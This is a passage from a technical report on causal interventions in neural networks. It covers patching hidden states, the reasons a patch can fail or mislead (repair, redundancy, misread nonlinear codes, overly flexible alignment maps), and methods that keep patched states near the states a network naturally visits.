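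A clean audit is therefore evidence only against pathways it can detect. In the same four language models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on units outside their range. The same criterion caught 80 to 94% of false successes when a planted pathway pushed units out of range, but at most 2.6% when it didn't.

The audit matters more when the intervention is optimized. On the pronoun task, Liu and Chen trained distributed alignment search in models that contained detectable pathways, and between 81 and 100% of its successes relied mostly on those pathways. Training rewards the right answer, and a planted shortcut can be easier to find than the model's own mechanism. These figures come from transformers, and comparable ones for recurrent networks don't seem to exist.

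Testing a patch in several contexts can reveal an artifact. The first patch in the table adds 1 whatever y was before, as a positive word would. The second adds 0, 1 or 2 depending on y, so three contexts are enough to expose it. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that this dependence on context is a general problem, because the measured effect of patching one component also includes interactions that depend on the state of the other components. In a well-studied GPT-2 circuit, components that matter only under certain conditions looked either irrelevant or more important than they were.

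An effect that varies between contexts isn't always an artifact. The effect of a patch should vary in the same way as the effect of the input it imitates, and the word "not", for example, changes "good" and "bad" in opposite directions. Testing every context is impossible, since even ten possible inputs give 100,000 five-step continuations. A researcher therefore has to choose the ones most likely to reveal a difference, such as those with inputs that open a gate or bring the state near a basin boundary.

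**Comparison with the native counterfactual.** The native counterfactual for both patches is the run with a positive word. The first patch matches it at every step, while the second follows the same path one step late, so the difference fades and the final outputs agree. Comparing only the final outputs would miss this delay. The most demanding test of whether a patch reproduces the input's effect is to compare the whole state at every step, under several continuations.

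A mismatch doesn't always count against a patch. Patching x by 1 moves the state directly to its final place on the line, without the delay that follows a word, so the early outputs differ from the native counterfactual but the later ones agree. This is good evidence that the position on the line stores the total, but it doesn't show how words change the total.

Patching the whole state from the source run provides another reference, because it involves no choice of direction. If a partial patch has a larger effect, the excess needs an explanation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that the effects of perpendicular parts of a patch add up, to first order, to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

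The two-variable example shows how this can depend on the horizon. Suppose the source state is (2, −1) and the target is (0, 0). Immediately after the patch, copying x alone changes the output by 2, the same as copying the whole state. In the long run, copying the whole state changes it by 1, copying x alone by 2, and copying y alone by −1. Copying x alone has twice the lasting effect of copying the whole state because it leaves out y, which would have reduced the total, not because it isolates a purer version of the stored variable.

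In language models, such an excess often comes from the search method. On a movie-review task, Tanyel and Ayvaz used distributed alignment search to find a single direction in the final internal state of a small Qwen model. Patching that direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input. The usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. When they changed only the objective, to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared.

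## What does it show when a patch has no lasting effect?

When a patch has no effect, or changes the output for only a few steps, the patched direction may be irrelevant to the behavior. But the network's dynamics may also have undone the change, redundant parts of the state may have restored the information, or the patch may have been based on a wrong assumption about how the network stores it.

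If a purely recurrent network's later behavior depends on something it read earlier, the hidden state must contain that information, even when a patch has no lasting effect. After a failed patch, it is still unclear where in the hidden state the information is and what form it takes.

### Four time courses

Four tiny networks show what to expect in each case. Two are the two-state and three-copy memories from earlier sections, both storing +0.96. The last, explained below, stores three tokens at different scales in a single number.

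| Explanation | Network and patch | Displacement of the patched unit at steps 0, 1, 2, 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Unit that keeps its value but feeds into nothing, raised by 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Never changes |
| Repair | Two-state memory, lowered to +0.3 | −0.66, −0.42, −0.17, −0.04 | Changes, then recovers |
| Redundancy | One of three copies, set to −0.96 | −1.92, −0.39, −0.15, −0.03 | Changes, then recovers |
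| Misread code | Layered memory, edited at the wrong scale | −2, 0, 0, 0 | The wrong token changes |

With redundancy, the displacement also appears in unpatched units. The two other copies are unchanged at step 0, but each is off by −0.39 at step 1 because all three copies follow their average. The patched copy also recovers from −0.96, where a memory with no other copies would stay.

The curves alone don't show whether a unit is redundant or irrelevant. The displacement of a unit that feeds into nothing may also decay, which looks like repair. And redundant parts don't always restore each other. If the output uses the larger of two copies, lowering one doesn't change the output however long the displacement lasts, just as with an irrelevant unit.

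Further interventions can help show why a patch had no lasting effect. If the network repairs small changes, a patch that crosses a threshold should last. In the two-state memory, a patch to +0.1 fades, but a patch to −0.1 flips the memory. If the network keeps redundant copies, patches that fail separately can succeed together. Setting two of the three copies to −0.96 makes the average −0.32, which flips the memory. If the network stores the information in another form, a differently shaped edit to the same units should work. Irrelevance is the hardest explanation to establish because it requires showing that no value of the unit matters in any context, which includes ruling out dormant changes.

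### Are off-manifold nulls uninformative?

Jazayeri and Afraz argue that the value of a null result depends on whether the perturbation stayed on the manifold. Researchers testing whether a variable influences behavior usually assume that the experiment won't put the variable in a state the system never visits. If it does, a null result has at least three possible causes. The brain area may be irrelevant, the perturbed neurons may span too few dimensions to control the behavior, or the neurons may contain the code but the perturbation misses it. Jazayeri and Afraz therefore count such results "among the least informative" null results. In one of their examples, researchers silenced one hemisphere in mice and the other hemisphere compensated.

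They consider a null result from an on-manifold perturbation meaningful. It means that either the activity only correlates with the behavior, or the experimenter has to perturb different neurons or more neurons.

Their argument also weakens a common kind of evidence, the double dissociation. For example, activating one cell type might change behavior A but not B, while activating another changes B but not A. Two of these four results are null, and each may only mean that the artificial activation didn't resemble what those cells do during that behavior.

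Much of the uncertainty in brain experiments arises because researchers can rarely measure the whole perturbed state. In an artificial network, they choose that state and can record every unit afterward. Suppose a unit is 0 or 2 on ordinary inputs and affects the output through max(0, x − 0.5). Patching it from 0 to −3 does not change the output, so from the behavior alone the unit looks irrelevant. Researchers can see from the recording that the patched value reached the function, which is flat below 0.5, so the obvious next step is to try a value above 0.5.

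Patching too few units is also easy to check for, since the experimenter can enlarge the patch until it covers the whole state, when it has to work. A complete recording helps less if the patch has missed the code, because the experimenter still needs a hypothesis about what the recorded numbers represent.

A null result from an off-manifold patch can therefore be more informative in an artificial network than in a brain. Even when a patch is on-manifold, a null result can be less informative than it seems. For example, if one of the three copies is set to −0.96, a value it often takes, the memory recovers even though that copy carries it. Jazayeri and Afraz allow for such cases, in which a perturbation is on-manifold for some of the neurons but off-manifold for the system as a whole.

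Grant and colleagues obtained a more conclusive null result in two-layer transformers trained on the counting task. They replaced the entire first-layer vector at the latest token with one from another sequence. In about 96% of trials, the transformers still produced the number of responses that the original sequence required. Because the patch replaced the whole vector with a natural one, the failure could not come from misunderstanding how the vector encodes the count or from patching too little of it. As noted earlier, these transformers recompute the count from the tokens.

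### Backups and counterweights

Redundancy is hard to detect by changing one part at a time. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that while the main part is working, a backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part in its activity, the output's sensitivity to it, and the effect of removing it alone.

A well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, which completes a sentence about Mary and John with the right name, illustrates the problem. Three attention heads normally supply the name, but removing them lowers the model's preference for it only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well lowers the preference by 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects.

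Gong and colleagues look for backup heads by removing the three main heads and measuring how much this increases the effect of removing each remaining head. This measure scored 0.94 at identifying the known backups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.67 for the best measure taken on the intact model. The score fell to 0.40 when they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so damage alone doesn't explain the result. In a recurrent network, an experimenter could clamp the patched unit and then patch the remaining units one by one, looking for effects that were absent before clamping.

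Some apparent compensation doesn't involve a backup. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing one attention layer increased the effect of another, and calls this self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures self-repair as the difference between a head's direct contribution to the output and the change in output when the head is ablated. If a head contributes 0.5 and the output falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

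But the figures would be the same if a later component always subtracted 0.3 in response to the head. Ablating the head would then remove both the 0.5 and the −0.3, a net loss of 0.2, without any repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) finds that compensation in a true-or-false task was passive in this way, because ablation released a coupling that already existed in the intact model.

Varying the size of the patch could distinguish a counterweight from an attractor in a recurrent network. A linear counterweight offsets the same fraction of every patch, whereas an attractor repairs only patches below a threshold size.

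### A memory stored in layers

The clearest example of a misread code comes from *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs to read up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them. During repetition, each token the network produced became its next input. Even the smallest networks, with 48 units, repeated 95% of sequences perfectly.

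The researchers first assumed that each position had its own linear subspace. They learned a rotation of the state after the last token, assigned the rotated coordinates to positions, and swapped some positions between two runs. When this failed in the smaller networks, they tried subspaces for pairs of neighboring tokens. Finally, they tried an edit that changes a token at a scale set by its position. The scores are the share of sequences that came out exactly as predicted:

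| Number of units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear swap, single tokens | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Linear swap, pairs of tokens | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Edit scaled by position | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The single-token swap had the hardest test, since it replaced about half of the positions at once while the other two methods changed one token at a time. The fairest comparison at 48 units is therefore between 0.01 and 0.83, which is almost as striking. A score of 0.00 means that no sequence came out entirely right, not that the swap had no effect.

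A one-number memory shows how such a code works. Let each token be +1 or −1, and store three of them as

h = i₁ + 0.4i₂ + 0.16i₃

The sequence (+, +, −) gives h = 1.24. To repeat it, the network outputs the sign of h, which is +, and subtracts that token at scale 1. This leaves 0.24, so the next output is +. Subtracting 0.4 leaves −0.16, so the last output is −. Each token outweighs all later tokens combined because the scale shrinks by more than half at each position. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because each output peels off a layer and exposes the next. Their toy model, built on the same principle and also with a factor of 0.4, learned the task perfectly.

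To change the middle token to −, we can't use a linear swap, because the state has only one direction and copying it replaces all three tokens. The correct edit subtracts 0.8, the difference between the tokens (2) times the middle token's scale (0.4). The state becomes 0.44, and the network outputs (+, −, −). If we subtract 2 instead, as though every token had a scale of 1, the state becomes −0.76 and the network outputs (−, +, −). Anyone who checked only the middle token would record a null result, although the edit changed the first token.

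Even the correct edit has no lasting effect on the state. The displacement stays at −0.8 until the network outputs the middle token, then drops to zero because each run subtracts the token it has just produced. It disappears because the network has used the information, not because it has repaired the change.

In the GRUs, the update gates produce the layers. In the large networks, each unit's gate closes sharply at a particular position and freezes what the unit holds, so different units store different positions. In the small networks, all the gates close gradually and together. For example, if the gates are 0.5, 0.167 and 0.063 at three successive tokens and the candidate depends only on the current token, the tokens get weights of 0.39, 0.16 and 0.06, each about 0.4 times the one before. A layered code needs only 30 directions to store 30 symbols in nine positions, whereas a separate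 direction for each symbol in each position would take 270.

The successful edit follows the same pattern:

h′ = h + s(j) ⊙ (e_new − e_old), where s(j) = gγʲ + βj + b

Here j is the position, e_new and e_old are learned vectors for the two tokens, and g, γ, β and b are learned separately for each unit. Fixing both γ and β at 1 reduced accuracy in the 64-unit networks from 87% to 21%, so the edit depends on using the right scale.

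Csordás and colleagues tested whether the linear swap was simply a poor method for small networks. They trained GRUs that didn't receive their own outputs during the repetition, and so couldn't peel off layers. With 64 units, the pair swap scored 0.95 in these networks. The method could therefore work at that size, but it didn't fit how the original networks encoded their inputs.

Some attempts to read out the sequence failed in the same way. In the original 64-unit networks, a linear decoder that predicted all the tokens at once recovered 1% of sequences, and a nonlinear one recovered 4%. But a decoder that removed each token before predicting the next recovered 97%.

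It is unclear how common such codes are. A layered memory suits a network that reads a sequence back in order, but not one that needs to jump to any position. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model.

### Counts that a rotation can't separate

A linear patch can also fail when the code is linear. In one version of the counting task, Grant and colleagues used the same token for demonstrations and responses. Swapping the count between GRU runs with a learned rotation then gave the predicted behavior in only 37% of trials, compared with 95% when the tokens differed. LSTMs scored 96% even with the shared token.

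The researchers then replaced the rotation with a general invertible linear map, and the GRU score rose to 99%. A linear map can separate quantities that the network stores along non-perpendicular directions, which a rotation can't do because it keeps the swapped coordinates at right angles to the rest. Suppose a state of two numbers stores the count c and the phase p as (c + p, p), so the count is the first number minus the second. To change a count of 3 to 5 in phase 1, the state should go from (4, 1) to (6, 1). A rotation that isolates the difference instead raises the first number by 1 and lowers the second by 1, giving (5, 0), which has the right count but changes the phase from 1 to 0.

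The number of swapped coordinates also matters. When the linear map could exchange only one coordinate, the GRU score fell to 68%. Jazayeri and Afraz describe this problem of too few dimensions.

Linear maps also fit a rival algorithm that counts demonstrations and responses separately, with scores of 97 and 98%, so the 99% doesn't prove that the network keeps a single count and a phase. Grant and colleagues point out that one can calculate the single count by subtracting one of these counts from the other. One can't recover the two counts from the single count, because a difference of 6 could come from ten demonstrations and four responses or from eight and two. The state therefore probably retains more than the difference. The researchers also don't conclude that these GRUs have distinct count and phase variables, as the GRUs with different tokens do. Swaps with a rotation had mostly failed,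 and when the researchers projected one network's states onto its two main directions of variation, the states moved the same way during the responses as during the demonstrations, instead of reversing.

Their linear maps couldn't fit every algorithm. The maps reached only 89% in these GRUs, and 72% in the GRUs trained with different tokens, for an algorithm that moves along a fixed interval in steps whose size depends on the count.

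### When an alignment fits too much

If a swap fails, a researcher can try a more flexible alignment map, but a sufficiently flexible one will succeed however the network solves the task. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it. The main conditions are that every input leaves a distinct hidden state and that every output is reachable from each layer. The map can then identify the input from the hidden state and write whichever state produces the required output, so in effect it does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

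Sutter and colleagues used nonlinear maps to align an algorithm for choosing the right name with language models whose weights were still random, and predicted the outcome of every swap. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only in a trained model. The nonlinear alignment failed when the test sentences used names that weren't in the data used to fit it. A researcher can run the same check on a recurrent network by fitting the alignment on some counts or symbols and testing it on others.

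The layered edit's success also needs to be interpreted cautiously. The edit scored 0.98 in 1,024-unit GRUs that didn't receive their own outputs, even though Csordás and colleagues say such networks can't use a layered code. Because each unit has its own scaling, the edit can imitate gates that close sharply at different positions. The argument that the small networks use layers therefore depends on the gradual gates, the failed linear swaps and the decoders as well as on the edit's success.

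Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that restricting the map to linear functions doesn't remove the risk. A linear map can combine two unrelated directions, one that only distinguishes inputs and one that steers the output. In a Pythia language model, they found an alignment under which the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural, though English has no such rule. Their map was only slightly more flexible than a rotation, and less flexible than the maps that Grant and colleagues used.

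The same method found an apparent "carry the one" variable in a Llama model that adds two-digit numbers. Deleting the variable's two directions lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, which suggests that the model doesn't rely on them. But this is a null result too, and the paper acknowledges that other components may have compensated. Also deleting possible backups, as Gong and colleagues do, would help rule that out.

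## How can an intervention be kept near states the network visits, and at what cost?

An experimenter can avoid many of the problems described so far by keeping the patched state close to states the network visits. Several methods do this, but each limits what the experiment can show.

### Changing the input

The safest intervention is to change the input and let the network compute the state. For example, to see what the counter does with a count of 5 instead of 3, we can give it two more demonstration tokens. The resulting state is natural as long as the new input is ordinary.

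An unfamiliar input may lead to a poor state. Liu and Chen gave their disc networks observations in which both components of one disc's velocity suddenly changed. The median error at the end of the 12-step prediction was 0.179 in networks trained only on undisturbed motion, 0.130 in networks also trained on changes to one component, and 0.050 in networks trained on changes to both as well.

Changing the input also changes everything the network computes from it, so the experiment doesn't show which part of the state carries the count. And the experimenter can reach only states that some input produces. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) shows that if a single number, such as the angle of a cue, determines the whole input over time, the states the network can reach at a given timestep form at most a curve, however many units it has. In many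 recurrent models of neuroscience tasks, one or two numbers determine the input.

### Swapping the whole state

Copying the entire hidden state from a real run at the same timestep also guarantees a natural state, although its combination with the remaining inputs may be new. Liu and Chen checked their patching procedure with such a swap. They added the complete difference between two runs' states, which reproduced the edited-input run within numerical tolerance in all 1,536 tests. This check can catch simple mistakes, such as patching only one of an LSTM's two state vectors.

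A successful swap of the whole state shows that the state contains the information, but not which directions hold it. In the maze experiments, inserting a whole settled state showed that it held the route. To find out which directions held the route, *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* had to randomize some directions, which probably produced states the agent never visits.

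A compromise is to search the recorded runs for a state that matches the target in everything except the variable of interest, then swap in that whole state. For the counter, this could be a state with the same phase and latest token but a count of 5. Anything the experimenter didn't think to match will change too.

### Projecting the patched state back

An experimenter can also patch part of the state and then move the result to a nearby natural state. The simplest correction replaces the patched state with the nearest recorded one. If the patch is small compared with the gaps between recorded states, the nearest one may be the state from before the patch, in which case the correction undoes the edit.

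Local PCA avoids such jumps. It takes the recorded states nearest to the patched state h′, computes their mean μ and their main directions of variation Q, and keeps only the part of the deviation that lies in those directions:

Π(h′) = μ + QQᵀ(h′ − μ)

In their paper on divergent representations, Grant and colleagues also use the discarded part, v = h′ − Π(h′), to test whether a divergence was harmless. They add v to a set of natural states and call the divergence harmless if the output never changes by more than a chosen tolerance.

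They say this test is only approximate, and their own ReLU network shows how it can mislead. There, the mean-difference patch turned two class B states into class A, one through a normally silent unit and the other through an ordinary unit. Projecting both patched states onto the line through the natural A states discards (0, 0, 0, −0.5) for the silent-unit flip and (0, 0, 0, 0.5) for the other. Adding (0, 0, 0, −0.5) to the four natural states changes none of their predicted classes, so the divergence behind the silent-unit flip counts as harmless under the test. Adding (0, 0, 0, 0.5) turns the B state (0, 0, 1, 1) into class A, so the other divergence counts as harmful. Comparing the scores instead of the classes would flag both.

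In a recurrent network, the direction of the projection also matters. Local PCA moves the state perpendicular to the nearby visited states, but the network's dynamics usually move it at a different angle. In the two-variable line attractor, for example, a perpendicular projection onto the line would remove the lasting effect of a patch to y, while the oblique projection described earlier preserves it.

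Projecting a hidden state onto the line attractor of a sentiment network would remove the state's normal departure from the attractor after "not", so it is better to project onto the states the network visits in the same context.

### Learned denoisers

A neural network can also learn the correction. Lamb, Binas and colleagues (2019), in *State-Reification Networks*, added random noise to hidden states and trained a denoiser r to remove it. When the noise has a small standard deviation σ, a well-trained denoiser moves a state toward states that are more common in training:

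(r(h) − h) / σ² → ∂ log p(h) / ∂h

where p is the probability density of the natural states. Lamb and colleagues call the method *state reification*. They built the denoiser into recurrent networks and trained the two together, so the networks could adapt to the correction. An experimenter who adds a denoiser to a finished network doesn't have this advantage.

Judging whether ten binary digits contain an odd number of ones requires a network to have only two states. On this task, state reification improved accuracy on new sequences by more than replacing plain units with GRUs did. Lamb and colleagues were less sure about the task of judging whether ones outnumber zeros, because a denoiser might merge tallies that have to stay distinct. State reification did no harm there, but it didn't help on long new sequences.

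A denoiser moves a patched state toward common states, which may not be where the dynamics would take it. Suppose a memory is normally at −1 or +1, equally often, and the boundary between the two basins is at 0.3. Without the denoiser, a patch to 0.2 would settle at −1. For noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best denoiser maps h to tanh(4h), which moves 0.2 to 0.66, so the memory settles at +1 instead. The denoiser's direction is even less reliable further from the natural states because, as Lamb and colleagues point out, training rarely samples such points.

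A newer method corrects edited activations with a diffusion model, the kind of model that generates images by gradually removing noise. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained one on a billion activations from Llama language models. They mix the edited activation half and half with noise, then remove the noise in 20 steps. More noise gives a stronger correction but preserves less of the edit. At the same steering strength, the language model's text was more fluent with the correction than without it.

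Luo and colleagues didn't apply the method to recurrent states. Their model processes one token's activation at a time, without its context, so a recurrent version built the same way couldn't distinguish a state that is natural for the current sequence from one that is natural only for some other sequence.

The correction also affects natural activations. Passing them through the diffusion model raised the prediction loss of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 0.05. An experimenter should therefore correct the unpatched run in the same way before comparing it with the patched run. After correcting a patched state, the experimenter can't tell whether the network would have repaired the patch on its own.

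### Waiting before reading the output

In a network with an attractor, the experimenter can wait a few steps after patching before reading the output. The network's dynamics then remove the off-manifold part in the right direction, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose a projection.

The necessary wait after an intervention depends on how quickly the displacement shrinks. A part of the displacement that halves at every step falls below 1% of its original size after seven steps, but one that shrinks by 1% per step takes 459 steps. Waiting doesn't help in a Mamba layer with fixed inputs, because natural and unnatural differences shrink alike.

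Waiting can make the state less natural if the network runs on its own output. Lamb and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict the next character of a text, then let it generate text without any patching. The denoiser's error was 3% higher than in runs on real text after 50 characters, 12% higher after 180 and 34% higher after 300. This drift came entirely from the network reading its own output, so a patched run needs to be compared with an unpatched run of the same length.

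Waiting for the state to settle also hides the patch's early effects. In the sentiment networks, for example, the effect of "not" on the next words is over by then. And a return to visited states doesn't rule out a hidden pathway.

### Learning the patch from natural differences

Some patches are more likely than others to land near visited states. Liu and Chen looked for them in the differences between natural runs.

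Liu and Chen took 1,024 pairs of runs that were identical up to step 7, when one disc's velocity changed in one run of each pair. Subtracting one run's hidden state from the other's gave 1,024 differences of 192 numbers each. A singular value decomposition, which is similar to PCA, found the four directions that best captured these differences. They then fitted a linear formula with a constant term to calculate how far to move along each direction, so a new patch doesn't require running the counterfactual first.

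In tests where both velocity components changed, changing the input passed in 97% of trials, projecting the true hidden difference onto the four directions passed in 94%, and the calculated patch passed in 90%. The restriction to four directions therefore lowered the pass rate by about 3 percentage points, and the formula lowered it by about another 4.

The patched state may be unnatural even though the patch resembles changes that the network makes by itself. After rescaling the hidden state so that its directions varied equally, Liu and Chen compared the natural response to changing both velocity components with the sum of the responses to changing each one separately. In networks of the kind they had patched, the mismatch was typically 62% of the average length of the two changes. It was 50% in networks that had also seen both components change in training, and 86% in networks that had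 seen no sudden changes. Adding two natural differences can therefore lead to a state that no input produces.

The method also can't isolate a variable that always changes along with another. If a change in velocity always alters some other quantity in the hidden state, the learned directions will contain both.

### Following a curve

Adding the difference between two visited states to a third may produce a state far from those the network visits, because the visited states lie on a curved surface. Several studies from 2026 therefore edit language model activations along a curve instead of the usual straight line.

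In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked a Llama model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages, which form a loop. When they moved the activation along the loop from one day to another, the model's answers passed through the days in between. When they moved it in a straight line instead, the answers jumped between days that aren't neighbors. Over four tasks, outputs along the curve were on average 2.8 times closer to the model's natural outputs than those along a straight line.

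Part of this advantage may instead arise because the straight-line edit replaced the entire activation with an average, while the curved edit replaced only the activation's 64 main components and left the rest unchanged.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar problem with straight lines. Researchers steered a language model that was predicting numbers drawn from a normal distribution, moving it from a mean of 300 toward 700. By the time the predicted mean reached 500, the predicted distribution was much too wide. Following the curve of the activations kept the width about right. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns the manifold from unlabeled data, which would help when nobody knows in advance how the states are ordered. Curved edits aren't always better. In *Curveball Steering* (2026), they generally helped most where the activations were most curved, but on a dataset about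 whether a model accepts correction, this relation was slightly reversed and the straight edit did better.

None of these four studies steers a recurrent hidden state. Wurgaft and colleagues come closest, with a GRU that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. But they fitted their curve to the output of the encoder, which turns each frame into 64 numbers for the GRU to read, so they changed the GRU's input rather than its hidden state. The position-dependent edit in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* changes a GRU's hidden state without assuming a fixed direction for each token, but it doesn't follow a fitted manifold.

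A recurrent version would probably need different curves for different contexts, since the visited states depend on the timestep and on recent inputs. It would also need to test whether the state stays near visited states after the next few updates, a test that feedforward models don't require.

### The counterfactual latent loss

Distributed alignment search optimizes only for the right output, so its training does not penalize unnatural states. The *counterfactual latent loss* adds a training target for the state itself.

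*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) introduced a loss for comparing two networks when researchers can record from one but can't intervene on it, as is often the case with a brain. Grant tested the loss on GRUs trained to count, treating one as though he could only record from it. When he later transplanted states into that GRU, the alignment trained with this loss worked better than the alternatives he tried.

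The target is a *counterfactual latent vector*, a natural state with the values that the patched state is supposed to have. If a patch should produce a count of 5 in the response phase, the target comes from ordinary runs that are in the response phase with a count of 5. For a patched state ĥ and a target h_CL, the loss is

L = ½ ‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ (ĥ · h_CL) / (‖ĥ‖ ‖h_CL‖)

The first term penalizes distance, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. The lowest possible value is −0.5, when the two states are identical.

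The two-unit line attractor, which stores a quantity as the difference between its units, shows how the loss guides the search. If the source is (0.7, 0.3) and the target run is at (0.3, 0.7), the natural state with the source's difference is (0.7, 0.3). Copying only the first unit gives (0.7, 0.7), with a loss of −0.38. A rotation that swaps the difference and keeps the sum gives exactly (0.7, 0.3), with a lower loss of −0.5, so training would favor the rotation.

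Grant and colleagues applied the loss to a 7-billion-parameter language model by adding it, multiplied by a weight, to the usual reward for correct outputs. Small weights brought the patched states closer to natural ones without making the swaps less accurate.

Their most precise figures come from artificial data. They trained a small feedforward network to sort vectors of 18 numbers into ten classes, with two of the numbers determining the class. They then trained the alignment on the counterfactual latent loss alone, applied only to the directions assigned to the two variables. The earth mover's distance between patched and natural states was 0.007, compared with 0.032 when training on outputs alone, and accuracy was 99.9% rather than 99.7%.

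When Grant and colleagues trained the alignments on one group of classes and tested them on another, those trained with the new loss also did better. Earth mover's distance accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new group.

This classifier has no later timesteps, so the result doesn't show how the loss would affect a patch that feeds back into a network. The loss covered only the directions assigned to the variables, so their combination with the rest of the state could still be unnatural. In a recurrent network, this might affect the output many steps later. Grant and colleagues warn that reducing the divergence doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways are gone and "only reduces the risk surface".

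The target can also be unnatural. Grant's original version used a single recorded state as the target, but the later paper allows an average of several, which may not even belong to the right class, as in the ReLU network. Once the training objective includes closeness to natural states, a good closeness score is weaker evidence that the patch is natural in other ways. Another measure, such as an activation audit, would be a more independent check.

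Finally, a suitable target has to exist. The dataset in the language-model experiment contained few exact matches, so Grant and colleagues generated an extra input for each patch. This works only if some input produces the required combination.

### Variables that always change together

Two variables often change together across all inputs. Every state the network visits then has matching values for both, so an intervention restricted to those states can't show which variable the network uses.

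For example, suppose a counting network stores both the number of demonstration tokens, c, and the number of timesteps so far, k. If every token before the trigger is a demonstration token, c and k are always equal when the trigger arrives. The network might use either to determine how many responses to give.

| State at the trigger (c, k) | Responses if the network uses c | Responses if it uses k |
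|---|---|---|
| Unpatched run: (3, 3) | 3 | 3 |
| Whole state from a longer run: (5, 5) | 5 | 5 |
| Only c patched: (5, 3) | 5 | 3 |

Only the unnatural state (5, 3) distinguishes the two explanations. Projecting it back to the visited states would make c and k equal again, so the experimenter could no longer tell the explanations apart. The counterfactual latent loss would have no target for (5, 3).

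Changing the training task can separate count from position. When Grant trained transformers to count, he made each token in the demonstration phase a "void" token with a probability of 20%. Void tokens take up a position but don't add to the count, so the transformers couldn't rely on position alone. But changing the training task produces a different network. Void tokens would be unfamiliar inputs to a network trained without them, and its response might be as hard to interpret as its response to a patch.

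Even with void tokens, c and k remain closely linked. After ten tokens the count is usually 7, 8 or 9, and it is 3 or less in fewer than one sequence in 1,000. If two linearly related variables have a correlation of 0.99, fixing one leaves the other only about 14% of its usual spread. A natural intervention could therefore separate c and k only slightly, and the effect might be too small to detect.

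A whole-state swap is enough to show that the state determines the number of responses. But to find out whether c or k determines that number, the experimenter has to accept an unnatural state and look for other evidence that the effect isn't an artifact.

### Learning the dynamics from strong interventions

Natural states can also be too limited for working out the dynamics. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues, 2026) studies what researchers can infer when they record many neurons but don't know the few underlying variables that drive them.

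One of their test systems is a model of decision-making with two stable states. One of its two variables follows

dx/dt = −0.6x³ + 2x + 0.1

This system has stable fixed points near 1.85 and −1.80, and the boundary between their basins is at about −0.05. Suppose all ordinary runs stay near 1.85. There, the system behaves almost exactly like one with a single fixed point to which every state returns. The two explanations differ only if something moves x by at least 1.9, so we can't distinguish them with small pushes, however many we try.

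Another difficulty is that different sets of underlying variables can produce the same recordings. With random noise of the usual kind, for instance, a researcher may be able to rotate the variables, adjust the equations to match, and fit the data equally well. Tolle and colleagues resolve this with interventions that set some variables to values independent of their past:

x(t+1) = m ⊙ g(x(t)) + Bu(t) + noise

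Here g is the normal dynamics, u is the stimulation and B determines which variables u reaches. The mask m is 0 for the variables being set and 1 for the others. In this report's terms, each pulse patches part of the state.

They prove that, under certain conditions, such data determine the variables and their dynamics up to order, scale and starting point. One condition is that for every pair of variables, some intervention sets exactly one of them. If two variables always change together in natural states, an intervention limited strictly to those states cannot set one without the other.

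In simulations of the two-state system, the accuracy of the recovered variables rose from near chance to almost perfect as the number of interventions in the training data increased from none to about 600. With the number of pulses held constant, varying their strength helped more than varying their timing. The fitted models reproduced the recordings almost perfectly even when the recovered variables were wrong.

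Researchers can read an artificial network's hidden state directly, but they often summarize a large network with a simpler model, such as a line attractor or a few interacting variables, fitted to states the network visits. Tolle and colleagues' guarantees hold only for the region that the training runs cover, including the parts reached through interventions. A summary fitted only to ordinary runs may therefore mispredict where a large patch will lead, and checking it requires patches that move the network outside the states it visits.
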